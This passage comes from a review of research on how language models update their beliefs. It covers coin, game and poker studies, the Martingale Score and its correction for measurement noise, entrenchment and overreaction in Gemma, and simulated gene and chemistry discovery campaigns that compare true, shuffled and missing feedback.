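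This is some of the clearest evidence for entrenchment within a single interaction, and it fits Bigelow and colleagues' finding that each additional example counts for less. But it may partly reflect how the model stores what it has seen. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 70% of the time and the other 30%. Each A should then multiply the odds in favour of the first type by 7/3, whether it comes in round 1 or round 15. If the model instead tracks the share of A moves, the fifteenth move can change that share by at most one fifteenth. A probe that reads this share would show shrinking updates, even if the model counted every move equally and still favoured the right opponent. A fixed amount of noise in the probe would then also lower the BCC.

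Sobotka and colleagues also found that in about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by choosing the best response to its decoded belief. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible gain over random play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have achieved 96% of the rest. Part of the shortfall came from a preference for the letter A. The model often chose the best action with a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but with a much lower probability when it was labelled B.

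A probe may pick up information that the network contains but doesn't use in its decisions. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activity towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy, its choices moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of games, compared with 50% by chance. But the gap also appeared when they used the model's stated beliefs, which require no probe. So at least some of the time, these models had learned enough to choose better but did not. For the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

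### Llama at the poker table

In poker, an observer can calculate an exact prior over the opponent's possible hands from the visible cards before anyone bets. The opponent's bets then provide evidence, because players bet differently with different hands. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain) compares 1,084 beliefs stated by Llama-3.1-70B with two posteriors, one based only on the cards and one that also uses the opponent's actions.

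The model's beliefs were closer to the card-only posterior, which Ilanyan and Jain take as a sign of belief inertia. The difference in distance was reliable but only 0.014 on a measure that cannot exceed 1. The model also started from the wrong prior. It gave "trash" hands a probability of 17% instead of the correct 66%, so it neglected the base rate of bad hands, which a model that held too firmly to the card probabilities would not do.

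Its updates were also three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was about 0.06. This can count as overreaction or underreaction, depending on the measure. The slope used to estimate b equals that correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spread of the model's updates to the spread of the correct ones. If the model's spread was three to six times too large, the slope was between about 0.2 and 0.4. On average, the model moved too little in the direction the evidence supported, while also making large movements unrelated to the evidence. It is better described as updating noisily from a wrong prior than as staying too close to a correct one.

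### What separates these results

The studies differ in how hard the evidence is to interpret. With coin flips, a model only has to count outcomes, but in poker it must judge how often an opponent would make a given bet with each possible hand. Sobotka and colleagues varied this difficulty. When the opponent followed one strategy throughout, probes on the larger models identified its type more than 75% of the time. When the strategy depended on whether the round was "red" or "blue", accuracy fell below 65%. A model that can't work out the likelihoods will fail to update correctly, which can look like attachment to a prior.

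Extended reasoning removed most of the inference loss in the four-button game. The models in the coin and BCC studies predicted text directly, and those in the main strategic experiments answered with only a letter, so the weak updating in those studies may not carry over to models that can write out the evidence first.

The way beliefs are measured can also make a model appear to update less than it does. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built a system that searches datasets for results that surprise a language model. They ask GPT-4o 30 times whether a hypothesis is true before it sees the experimental result and 30 times afterwards, then pool both sets of answers to calculate the posterior. If the model answers "true" 27 times before and 3 times after, its share of "true" answers falls from 90% to 10%, but the pooled belief is Beta(31,31), with a mean of 0.50.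 Pooling is a workable way to flag surprising results, but as a measure of updating it would make even a complete reversal look like a move halfway.

None of these experiments combined a strong, known prior with letting the model make its own choices. The four-button game could do so with a small change. If the instructions gave button A a 70% chance of being the biased one and each of the others 10%, A would start out seven times as likely as C. Four reds in a row from C, with no samples from A, would be enough to make C the better guess. A model that always guessed the button it thought most likely, but gave its prior twice the weight of the evidence, would need seven reds in a row to switch to C.

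## Statistical tests of belief change without a known answer

When a model forecasts an election or judges a paper, nobody can calculate the posterior it should reach. Researchers can still use the martingale property to check whether its beliefs change rationally. Falck, Wang and Holmes used this property to test in-context learning. The check requires only a record of the model's successive beliefs.

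### Why a rational agent cannot predict its next change of mind

An agent that expects its belief to rise already has a reason to raise it. Once it has done so, the average change it expects from the next piece of evidence is zero.

Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.25 and is about to see a signal that is right 80% of the time. It expects a positive signal with probability 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. A positive signal would raise its belief to 0.57, and a negative one would lower it to 0.08. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.25. The belief will probably fall, but a rise would be larger, so the expected change is zero. The agent may still be able to predict the size of the change, since beliefs move little after the agent has seen most of the evidence.

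### Two measures of irrational change

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. They record a starting belief and a later belief for many questions, then fit a line:

later belief − starting belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which is zero for a rational agent. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which is entrenchment. At M = 0.1, two claims that start at 0.80 and 0.20 move a further 0.06 apart. A negative score means that high and low beliefs tend to move closer together, which is a sign of overreaction, because an agent that responds too strongly to new evidence gives up too much of its starting belief.

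The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a second measure, excess movement. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a belief p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). On average, a rational agent's movement equals its reduction in uncertainty. In the example above, both are 0.056. Excess movement is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty, so a positive value indicates overreaction and a negative value indicates entrenchment. An agent that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5 has a movement of 0.32 and no reduction in uncertainty, so its excess movement is 0.32.

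Both measures can be related to b, the weight on evidence in the weighted form of Bayes' rule. The table assumes that the agent starts with a belief of 0.80 in half the claims and 0.20 in the other half, that these beliefs match how often the claims are true, and that the agent sees one signal that is right 80% of the time.

| Weight on evidence, b | Martingale Score | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|
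| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | +0.05 | −0.009 |
| 0.5 | +0.06 | −0.011 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.22 | +0.040 |

An agent that ignores all evidence gets a perfect result on both measures, because its beliefs never change and so cannot change predictably. An agent that gives evidence a quarter of its proper weight also gets nearly the same score as one that gives it half.

Miscalibrated starting beliefs also affect the score. If a model assigns 90% probability to claims that are true 70% of the time and then updates correctly, the same signal lowers its belief to about 87% on average. With matching errors at the low end, its score is −0.08, so a model with too strong a prior can appear to overreact. If a model assigns 60% to claims that are true 80% of the time, correct updating raises its belief to 67% on average, and it appears entrenched.

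### Entrenchment in a model's own reasoning

He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models in three domains. The models forecast events decided after their training data ended, taken from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. They assessed opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post views and invite counterarguments. Acting as conference chairs, they also accepted or rejected machine-learning papers based on abstracts and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. It received either no special system prompt, an instruction to think critically about its prior opinion, or an instruction to argue only for its existing belief.

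With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain had positive scores, 48 of them statistically significant. The average was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.06 for paper reviews and 0.10 for r/ChangeMyView. The published average for paper reviews is 0.086, apparently because it ignores the minus signs of three negative scores. Asking for critical thinking made almost no difference overall: the average was 0.072, compared with 0.075 for no special prompt. Debate seemed to help in forecasting, where 12 of 18 scores were slightly negative and none differed significantly from zero. For paper reviews, all 18 debate scores were positive.

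These scores are per reasoning step, so small values can add up. If a slope of 0.10 held for five steps, two claims that started at 0.80 and 0.20 would end up close to 1 and 0.

Very little of this concerns how models respond to outcomes. In the forecasting task, the model received a question and then reasoned about it, so the only new evidence was text it had written itself. The conference chair had the reviews from the beginning. He et al. say they studied only models' internal reasoning and leave responses to external evidence for future work. A model whose reasoning reinforces its first opinion might still abandon a slot machine after a run of losses. The results may also reflect how people write, since an essay often states a view cautiously and then builds a case for it.

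Martingale Scores are harder to dismiss as a matter of style because they were linked to accuracy in forecasting. Combinations with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores, which measure the squared error of probability forecasts. With step-by-step reasoning, combinations with a Martingale Score near zero had slightly better Brier scores than the 0.25 expected from always answering 50%, and those near 0.04 had worse ones. If the models had started out too cautious and corrected themselves, higher Martingale Scores should have gone with better forecasts. However, the comparison is between groups of forecasts, so it doesn't establish that entrenchment caused the errors. He and colleagues did not find the same link for paper reviews, possibly because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable.

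### How measurement noise imitates overreaction

Researchers can't observe a model's belief directly, so He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and estimate a probability after every step. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* that any error in those estimates biases the score. They credit Claude Opus 4.8 with noticing the problem during a search for bugs, although its proposed correction was insufficient.

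Suppose the true belief stays at 0.50 but the first reading is 0.60. The next reading will probably be closer to 0.50, so a belief that looked high appears to fall. The error enters the starting belief with a plus sign and the change with a minus sign. If the errors are independent, with variance σ², the measured slope is

measured M = (covariance of true change and true belief − σ²) / (variance of true belief + σ²)

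For a rational agent, the covariance is zero. But if true beliefs have a variance of 0.04 and the noise has a variance of 0.01, the measured score is −0.01/0.05 = −0.20, which makes the rational agent appear to overreact.

With the same variances, the measured score equals 0.8 times the true score, minus 0.20. An agent with a true score of +0.10 would have a measured score of −0.12, so noise can make entrenchment look like overreaction. Negative scores therefore need correction before they count as evidence of overreaction. When the noise is independent, a positive measured score is an underestimate. For example, a measured score of +0.08 would imply a true score of +0.35.

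Excess movement has the same bias. If a belief never changes but is measured with a noise variance of 0.01, it appears to move by 0.02 at every step with no reduction in uncertainty.

Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using the previous reading of the belief in place of the current one:

corrected M = covariance(change, previous reading) / covariance(current reading, previous reading)

The error in the previous reading does not affect the measured change, so it drops out. The correction for excess movement relies on the fact that a misread belief appears to jump and then jump back. It estimates the noise from this tendency of successive changes to reverse, then subtracts it. An agent that truly overreacts also reverses itself, so this correction may remove some real overreaction. In 300 simulated campaigns with a rational agent, the corrections changed the slope from −0.035 to +0.002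 and excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001. The corrected measures still showed overreaction when applied to language models in simulated laboratory campaigns.

It is hard to say how much noise affected the results of He and colleagues. Other language models' estimates of the beliefs correlated with GPT-4o's at about 0.75 to 0.78. If all of that disagreement came from errors that were independent at each step, a rational model would have scored about −0.23, and the positive scores would greatly understate the entrenchment. But GPT-4o estimated every belief for a chain of reasoning in a single pass, so its errors probably persisted from one step to the next and largely canceled out of the measured change.

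The single pass could also have raised the scores. The judge was told to use only the steps so far, but it could see the whole chain, including the conclusion. Suppose its estimate of each starting belief already included a fifth of the change that followed. If true starting beliefs had a variance of 0.04 and the changes a variance of 0.02, a rational model would score +0.08, about as high as the reported scores. Showing the judge one step at a time would prevent this.

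### Weak and strong signals

Whether an agent overreacts may depend on how strong the evidence is. As described earlier, people overreact to signals that are right less than about 64% of the time and underreact to stronger ones. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people perceive a signal's strength imprecisely, so their estimate of it shifts towards an intermediate value. People who scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection overreacted and underreacted more, and practice reduced both errors.

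The same pattern appears in markets. Augenblick and colleagues calculated excess movement from over 5 million sports bets and over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Long before an outcome was decided, when news is weakly informative, prices moved more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Close to the outcome, they generally moved too little. Noise in prices could explain some of the early excess but not the later shortfall, because noise only adds movement.

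*On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) reports a separate experiment with partly consistent results. People gave more weight to a weaker signal than to a stronger one, but they did not overreact to a signal that was right 60% of the time. They also gave more weight to a prior they felt confident in.

The evidence for language models is incomplete. Akke and colleagues cite *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) as showing that language models share the human pattern and overreact when a signal is weak. But its main experiments, which are psychology questions and two tasks from experimental economics, don't present single signals that vary in strength. The most relevant experiment is a forecasting task in which models saw 40 values of a random series and predicted the next ones. Forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash implied that too much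 of each deviation from the average would carry over, while larger models from the same families came close to the correct amount. This shows that some older models overreact to recent values, but it doesn't establish that models switch to underreacting when evidence is strong.

*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) used signals weak enough to test half of the pattern. In one example, cage A held four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B held three of each. A die roll picked the cage, with a 30% chance of cage A. The model saw six draws from that cage, three of each letter, and had to name it. Each ball was about as informative as a signal that is right 57% or 60% of the time. ChatGPT's choices were worse than people's with GPT-3.5 but nearly perfect with GPT-4o.

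An agent can overreact to evidence and still choose almost perfectly. In the example, the correct odds are 3.3 to 1 in favour of cage B. An agent that gave the draws twice their proper weight would arrive at odds of 4.7 to 1 and name the same cage.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) also measured confidence and found that it rose significantly when models received more reliable evidence, though accuracy did not always rise with it. The models could evidently tell strong evidence from weak, but this result doesn't show whether their confidence changed by the right amount.

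Another test is whether the order of the evidence changes a model's conclusion. Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence should lead to the same posterior in any order, as long as the order itself carries no information. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide over three rounds whether to convict a defendant. All of them departed from Bayes' rule, even when the prompt told them to follow it. Convictions fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. The paper attributes this to models discounting later, weak evidence that contradicts an earlier commitment. The models could also have overreacted to the weak evidence, so the cause of the order effect is less certain than the effect itself.

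### Clinging to an answer and giving way to criticism

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found both entrenchment and overreaction in the same model. Their main tests used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Gemma chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice attributed to a fictitious second language model, and then gave a final answer. The experimenters set the advice and the adviser's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. They either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". They calculated confidence from the probabilities Gemma assigned to the two options, so they knew its prior even when its first answer was hidden.

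Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its initial answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%, respectively. With no advice, seeing its initial answer made Gemma overconfident by 21 percentage points, while its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden.

Opposing advice also had too much influence. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence changed 2.58 times as much as an ideal observer's would have. When the answer was visible, the ratio was 2.0 after adjusting for the confidence boost from seeing it. Supporting advice had close to the right effect, with a ratio of 1.095.

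The two errors can coexist because one adds a bonus to the model's confidence in its own answer and the other multiplies the effect of contradiction. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident and receives opposing advice that is right 70% of the time. An ideal observer would drop to 63% and keep the answer. When its answer is hidden, Gemma's confidence drops 2.58 times as much, to about 37%, and it switches. When its answer is visible, the drop is twice the ideal observer's, or 34 points, but the bonus adds back 21, leaving Gemma at 67%. It keeps its answer and ends up slightly more confident than the ideal observer, even though it overreacted to the advice. This calculation applies average effects to a single case, but it roughly matches the overall results. After opposing advice, Gemma was underconfident by 30 points when its answer was hidden and overconfident by about 9 when it was visible.

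Gemma's tendency to keep visible answers more often than hidden ones seems to depend on whose answer it is. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model, Gemma changed it about equally often whether it was visible or hidden. Copying doesn't explain the effect, because in a simple task of picking the even number, Gemma changed 74.5% of its answers when shown a wrong one as its own, compared with 8.8% when shown its real answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

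The experiment also provides some of the missing evidence on weak signals. An ideal observer would abandon an answer only if its confidence were lower than the opposing adviser's accuracy. With its answer hidden, Gemma usually switched when its confidence was below 77%, even though the adviser was right only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. For advisers who were right 60% and 70% of the time, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. In log odds, Gemma gave the 60% advice about 6 times its proper weight and the 70% advice about 3.8 times, so it overweighted the weaker advice more, as people do. Imprecision about the advice's strength can't fully explain this, because Gemma did not overweight supporting advice with the same stated accuracies nearly as much.

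Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential to disagreement, but they did not compare models with and without that training. They also note that simple deference would make a model overweight agreement too.

These two effects could explain some of the conflict between entrenchment and overreaction in other studies. A model that reasons step by step can see its earlier text and gets no outside evidence against it, so the bonus for its own answer should produce a positive Martingale Score. A model that receives surprising results from outside can overreact to them. Prompts in bandit tasks often combine both conditions, because they list the model's past choices alongside their outcomes. Schubert and colleagues found that Claude's tendency to learn more from wins than from losses disappeared when the prompt said that someone else was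 choosing, much as Gemma's attachment to its answer did. Repeating the two-planet task with the earlier visits attributed to another player would show how much of the models' persistence comes from seeing their own choices.

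## Simulated laboratory campaigns with true, shuffled and missing results

A search for useful genes or chemicals is a bandit task with so many arms that an experimenter can try only a small share of them. Researchers simulate such a search by giving a language model a goal, such as finding the genes that control an immune signal, and asking it to choose a batch of experiments. A program looks up the outcomes in existing laboratory data, adds them to the prompt and asks for the next batch. At the end, the researchers count the hits, which are the chosen genes or chemicals whose measured effect passed a set threshold.

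The model begins with a strong prior because it was trained on a lot of text about genes and chemicals. It also has to generalise from its results, since it rarely tests the same item twice. If one part of a protein complex is a hit, for example, the other parts become more promising. A high score can therefore come from the prior, the results, both, or even memory of the published data. Akke and colleagues dropped one dataset from their main analysis because every model named one of the three best candidates, out of fewer than 200, in its first batch. The models stopped doing this when generic labels replaced the real names.

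### What shuffled results can show

The shuffled-feedback control tests whether a model was using its results. The researchers repeat the campaign but randomly reassign the results among the tested items before adding them to the prompt. The prompt still contains the same items and number of hits, but the model can no longer learn which items were hits. If each batch of 100 genes contained five hits, the shuffled hit labels would include a true hit in only about one batch in four.

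If the model finds fewer hits with shuffled results than with true ones, it must have been using the true ones. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because shuffled results are false as well as uninformative. A model that relies on them will be misled and may do worse than a model given no results at all. Researchers can separate the effect of losing true results from the effect of receiving false ones by adding a third condition, in which the model sees what it has tested but not the results.

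If shuffling the results doesn't change the number of hits, the model may have ignored the results, or it may have changed its choices in response without improving them. If the researchers shuffled results only within each batch, the model could still learn which batches had gone well.

The campaign may also have been too short for the results to change the model's choices. Suppose a model gives odds of 9 to 1 that 20% of the genes in a family are hits rather than 4%, and the true figure is 4%. The KL divergence is 0.11 per gene, so it should take about 20 tests to make the odds even. A model that spread 128 genes over 15 families would test eight or nine from each family per round. It could update correctly and still favour the wrong family in the second and third rounds of a five-round campaign.

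### No difference with shuffled results

In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) ran five rounds of 128 genes on five datasets, each covering more than 18,000 genes. They are a different group from the one behind the coin-flip study. They used BioDiscoveryAgent, without its external tools. This existing system asks a language model to choose each batch of genes.

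In the IL2 dataset, which concerns production of the immune signal interleukin-2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 hits with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. Over all five datasets, it averaged 53.1 hits with true results and 54.1 with shuffled ones. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 36.5 and 39.1, and Qwen-2-7B averaged 27.8 and 30.0. With five runs per condition, the small advantages for shuffled results are probably noise. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these agents are insensitive to experimental feedback.

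Choosing 640 genes at random from 18,000 would give about 31 hits per dataset. Qwen did no better than that, so it gained nothing from its prior or its results, and shuffling the results could barely lower its hit count. The comparison is more informative for Claude, which found about 70% more hits than chance. Its prior seems to account for all of the difference.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the results contained information that a better learner could use. They gave two statistical methods the language model's own embeddings, which represent each gene as a list of numbers. The first method, linear UCB (upper confidence bound), predicts a gene's effect from a weighted sum of those numbers. The second, a Gaussian process, predicts the effect from tested genes with similar embeddings.

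Linear UCB with Qwen's embeddings found more hits than Qwen on all five datasets. With Llama's embeddings, it found more than Llama on three, including one where it found 72 hits to Llama's 44. The Gaussian process found 147.8 hits on IL2, far more than either model, but did worse than random choice would on the other four datasets. The results were therefore sometimes very informative, but no single method used them reliably.

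This comparison did not include Claude, but even with shuffled results, Claude found more hits on three of the five datasets than either statistical method did with true results. In a campaign of only five rounds, a good prior can help more than the ability to learn from results.

### A gain that vanished under shuffling

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, reached the opposite conclusion with newer models. Their data came from Cell Painting, a technique that photographs stained cells after researchers disable one gene at a time. For each of ten image features, the model had ten rounds to find the genes that affected it, testing 100 per round from a library of about 8,000. They ran 800 campaigns, ten for each feature in every condition.

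Choosing at random found 11.0 hits on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 20.4 when it saw no results, 29.3 with true results and 18.4 with shuffled ones. A more elaborate agent, which also kept a written list of hypotheses and saw which other image features each gene had changed most, found 31.4.

The paper's main reported gain, 13.0 hits, comes from comparing this elaborate agent with the simpler one given shuffled feedback. When the two agents have the same design, the difference is 10.9 hits (p = 0.003), still a gain of 59%. Of those 10.9 hits, 8.9 come from the benefit of true results and 2.0 from the harm done by false ones.

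The harm from shuffled results was not statistically significant on average, but it was large for some features. In one case, the model found 14.3 hits with true results, 12.8 with none and 7.6 with shuffled ones. Comparing true results only with shuffled ones would overstate the benefit of learning as 6.7 hits, when true results added only 1.5 over having none. Still, the harm is evidence that the model acted on what it read.

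The abstract also reports that the effect of feedback rose from 0.8 hits (p = 0.32) with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 11.0 (p = 0.003) with Sonnet 4.6. This comparison isn't matched either, because the second figure comes from the elaborate agent. The simpler agent's average scores imply a rise from 1.7 to 8.9.

Much of that rise may have had little to do with weighing evidence. When Sonnet 4.5 saw its results, 45% of the genes it proposed were not in the library, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. They were real genes from sensible families, but the model had ignored the list of available ones, so the program replaced its invalid choices with random picks. If 1.1% of those random picks were hits, about 3.1% of the genes that Sonnet 4.5 itself chose from the library were hits with feedback and 2.5% without. For Sonnet 4.6, the figures are 3.1% and 2.1%.

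This calculation somewhat favors the older model, because hits become scarcer as a model works through its best candidates. It still suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had learned something from its results but often failed to turn what it learned into a valid experiment. Wainrib and colleagues acknowledge that the newer model differs in several ways and that they can't attribute the improvement to any one difference.

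The prompt also listed the most common opening letters among the names of successful genes and included an instruction to look for similar names. Related genes often share such prefixes, so the model could benefit from its results by following the instruction, without having to find the pattern on its own.

### Results removed instead of shuffled

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, September 2026) studied CRISPR screens, which use gene editing to test the effects of thousands of genes. To avoid false leads, the study left out the hit labels but kept the list of genes that the model had already tested. It used 20 screens of about 20,000 genes each, with ten rounds of 100 genes.

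For all three studies, the table gives the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice. The figures for Gupta and colleagues are averages over five datasets and assume libraries of 18,000 genes.

| Study | Model | True results | Shuffled results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Qwen-2-7B | 0.9 | 1.0 | |
| Gupta and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 | 1.3 | |
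| Gupta and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.7 | 1.7 | |
| Wainrib and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.98 | | 1.83 |
| Wainrib and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.66 | 1.67 | 1.85 |
| Edwards and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | | 2.32 |
| Edwards and colleagues | Kimi-K2.6 | 3.00 | | 2.72 |
| Edwards and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | | 3.55 |
| Edwards and colleagues | GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | | 3.65 |
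| Edwards and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | | 4.38 |

Removing the outcome labels lowered the scores of all five models that Edwards and colleagues tested this way, so these models do use experimental results. But the models kept between 80% and 91% of their advantage over random choice without seeing any outcomes. The results also contained information that the models did not use. In one screen, a small network that Edwards and colleagues had trained on past screens found 11 hits in its fourth batch with the earlier labels and 7 without them.

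The benefit was also nearly the same for every model, between 0.28 and 0.35, although their scores without labels ranged from 2.32 to 4.38. The better models in this group had better priors and learned no more from their results than the weaker ones.

### Capability, task or control

Gupta and colleagues found no effect of feedback, although five runs on each of five datasets should have been enough to detect a gain of 59%, as in the Cell Painting study. A gain of that size would have raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 54 hits to about 86. Capability probably explains part of the difference, since their models were older and two were very small. However, the benefit of feedback was nearly constant across models in the CRISPR study, which suggests that once models can follow the format, more capable ones don't necessarily learn more from their results.

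The tasks differed in testing budget and rounds of feedback, and both differences should matter. The model in the Cell Painting study could test an eighth of the library and saw nine rounds of results before its last batch. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the model could test 3.6% of the library and saw four rounds of results. With a larger budget, a model that finds one hit in a protein complex can test all the other members.

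The prompts also differed. Wainrib and colleagues told the model to exploit its hits and supplied the name prefixes. Edwards and colleagues told the model to use "only your knowledge of biology", which may have discouraged it from learning. Edwards and colleagues also selected screens on which a language model could already make reasonable predictions, which favours the prior.

The type of control explains less of the difference between the two studies. In the Cell Painting study, false leads account for only 2.0 hits of the 10.9-hit gap. True results raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 44% over no results, while the corresponding gains in the CRISPR study were 8% to 14%. The task and the prompt therefore seem to explain most of the difference. Running Sonnet 4.6 on the five datasets of Gupta and colleagues, with the original prompt and then with the name prefixes, would test this directly.

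### Beliefs that overreacted and choices that stayed close

A model's hit count is weak evidence of what it believed. Akke and colleagues measured beliefs and choices in the same campaigns, using seven datasets that included chemical reactions, proteins and metal catalysts. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5, chose 3 to 10 experiments in each of ten rounds.

The study varied the semantic prior through the prompt. One version gave the real names and properties of the chemicals. Another usually kept the properties but replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1". The third removed the chemistry and described the options as cars, trees and birds. Compared with the third version, real chemistry helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments would, but the 95% interval ran from −0.2 to 2.6 batches. No configuration clearly beat the average of the statistical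 methods.

Another language model measured the models' beliefs by reading each chain of reasoning and estimating the probability that each option, such as a particular solvent, belonged to the best combination. All five models overreacted with all three prompts, according to both the noise-corrected Martingale Score and excess movement. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. Overreaction was similar in all three conditions, though it should have been weaker with the real names if an attachment to chemical knowledge had limited how far beliefs moved.

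However, the negative scores don't necessarily mean that the models gave each result too much weight, because an agent that starts out overconfident and then updates correctly also gets a negative score. On a rough test of whether the favoured options were good ones, the models' beliefs had Brier scores of about 0.30, worse than always answering 50%. Excessive confidence in an initial guess or an early result could therefore account for some of the measured overreaction, though neither this explanation nor overweighting of results supports entrenchment.

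The models' choices look conservative. They were closer to the combinations already in the prompt than the choices of every statistical method except directed evolution, which changes one component of the best combination found so far. In one of the reaction datasets, that rule would allow only 21 of 1,728 options. Extended reasoning made the models' choices even less varied. Akke and colleagues call this tendency context-stickiness.

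A model can overreact to results and still make sticky choices. If it becomes too confident after one good result, it will fill its next batch with close variants of that experiment. It then looks committed to an expectation, but that expectation came from recent data, not its training.

The models' reasoning also mentioned exploration in 92% of rounds, and they usually tested at least one of the options they had named for exploration. But stronger stated intentions to explore were not associated with more distant choices. Trying one untested ligand in the best reaction so far can fairly be called exploration, but it reveals little about the rest of the search space. Adding a one-sentence instruction to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty did not significantly change how widely the models searched.

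### Removing the history

Akke and colleagues then removed the table of past experiments from the prompt. To let the language model keep learning, they gave it a tool that fitted a statistical model to all the results and recommended candidates. Without the table, the language model's choices became about as uncertainty-seeking as those of Thompson sampling, and its stated intention to explore matched its exploration more closely.

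The runs without history also had the tool's filters switched off, which meant the model couldn't include or exclude particular options. In a follow-up with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, removing the history increased exploration whether or not the filters were on, while removing the filters alone did little. Removing the history was therefore the main cause of the increase. The effect may still be partly mechanical, because a model that can't see past experiments has to rely more on the tool, and the tool explores well. More exploration did not detectably improve performance in the main comparison.

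This experiment removed the tested items and their outcomes together, so it can't show whether the models were sticking to the items or the outcomes. Leaving the items in the prompt and hiding only their outcomes, as Edwards and colleagues did, would separate the two.

Akke and colleagues suggest that the models of Gupta and colleagues may have been sensitive to feedback even though shuffling it made no difference. Shuffling leaves the same items in the prompt, so a model that searches near those items might find about as many hits either way. This explanation works only if the model searches near everything it has tested. A model that searches near its apparent successes would follow the shuffled labels to the wrong genes and lose hits, as Sonnet 4.6 did on some features. General overreaction to results would make that loss larger, so it is hard to reconcile with the earlier study's result.

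### A good ligand that two models avoided

The models did keep some chemical priors despite the results. In one reaction dataset, the best of 12 ligands (molecules that bind to the metal catalyst) was CgMe-PPh, which did not appear in two large collections of training text. X-Phos, a much better-known ligand, appeared 435 times in them.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4's choices that used CgMe-PPh |
|---|---|
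| Real names and properties | 5.6% |
| Generic labels and properties | 22.3% |
| No chemistry | 48.5% |

With real names, GPT-5.4 picked the best ligand, CgMe-PPh, less often than the 8.3% expected from random choice. It picked X-Phos 63.3% of the time. Both the name and the chemical properties of CgMe-PPh seem to have made GPT-5.4 less likely to choose it, since its use more than doubled each time one of them was removed from the prompt. Qwen3.5 used CgMe-PPh 12.7% of the time with real names and 33.9% with no chemistry. The other three models showed no significant avoidance.

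GPT-5.4 seems mainly to have failed to gather evidence about the ligand CgMe-PPh. It used the ligand in 5.6% of experiments, or fewer than three of the 50 in an average campaign, and in a fifth of its campaigns its reasoning never mentioned the ligand. A strong local prior can therefore persist even in a model that overreacts to the results it sees. In some rounds the model described CgMe-PPh as potentially valuable to explore but still didn't choose it, so part of the problem was that it didn't act on its own reasoning.

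On a protein dataset, the models' prior was too optimistic about the amino acid tryptophan when the prompt named TrpB, an enzyme that helps make it. The models chose tryptophan for 6.5% of positions in their first batch, compared with 4.8% when the prompt left out the enzyme's name, although tryptophan is rare among the best variants. Over the whole campaign, the difference was no longer significant. The models partly corrected themselves after testing the amino acid they overrated, whereas GPT-5.4 rarely tested the ligand it underrated, as expected of an agent that under-explores.

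A third preference didn't depend on chemical knowledge. In the catalyst dataset, all the models tended to begin with mixtures of only two metals, although most of the good catalysts contained four. They did so even when the prompt described no chemistry, so the preference probably came from a general habit of starting with simple experiments.

### Noisy measurements

In most of these campaigns, retesting an item would have given the same result. Real measurements vary, so a model has to decide whether a high reading reflects a good candidate or random error. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) built a campaign in which every reading had random error with a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value. The candidates were four-letter strings, and their values came either from an artificial formula or from one of two real proteins, with the amino-acid names scrambled. The models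 therefore had almost no semantic prior.

Each model had 60 measurements over 15 rounds. The program rejected any order for a candidate outside the top 7%, and the model had to propose another. At the end, the model named one candidate as the best. The table shows the share of measurements that repeated an earlier candidate and the true value of the final choice, for the artificial formula and for a protein called GB1. The best possible value is 8.76 for both. The simple rule tests close variants of its best candidate so far and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. The researchers tuned this number separately for each task.

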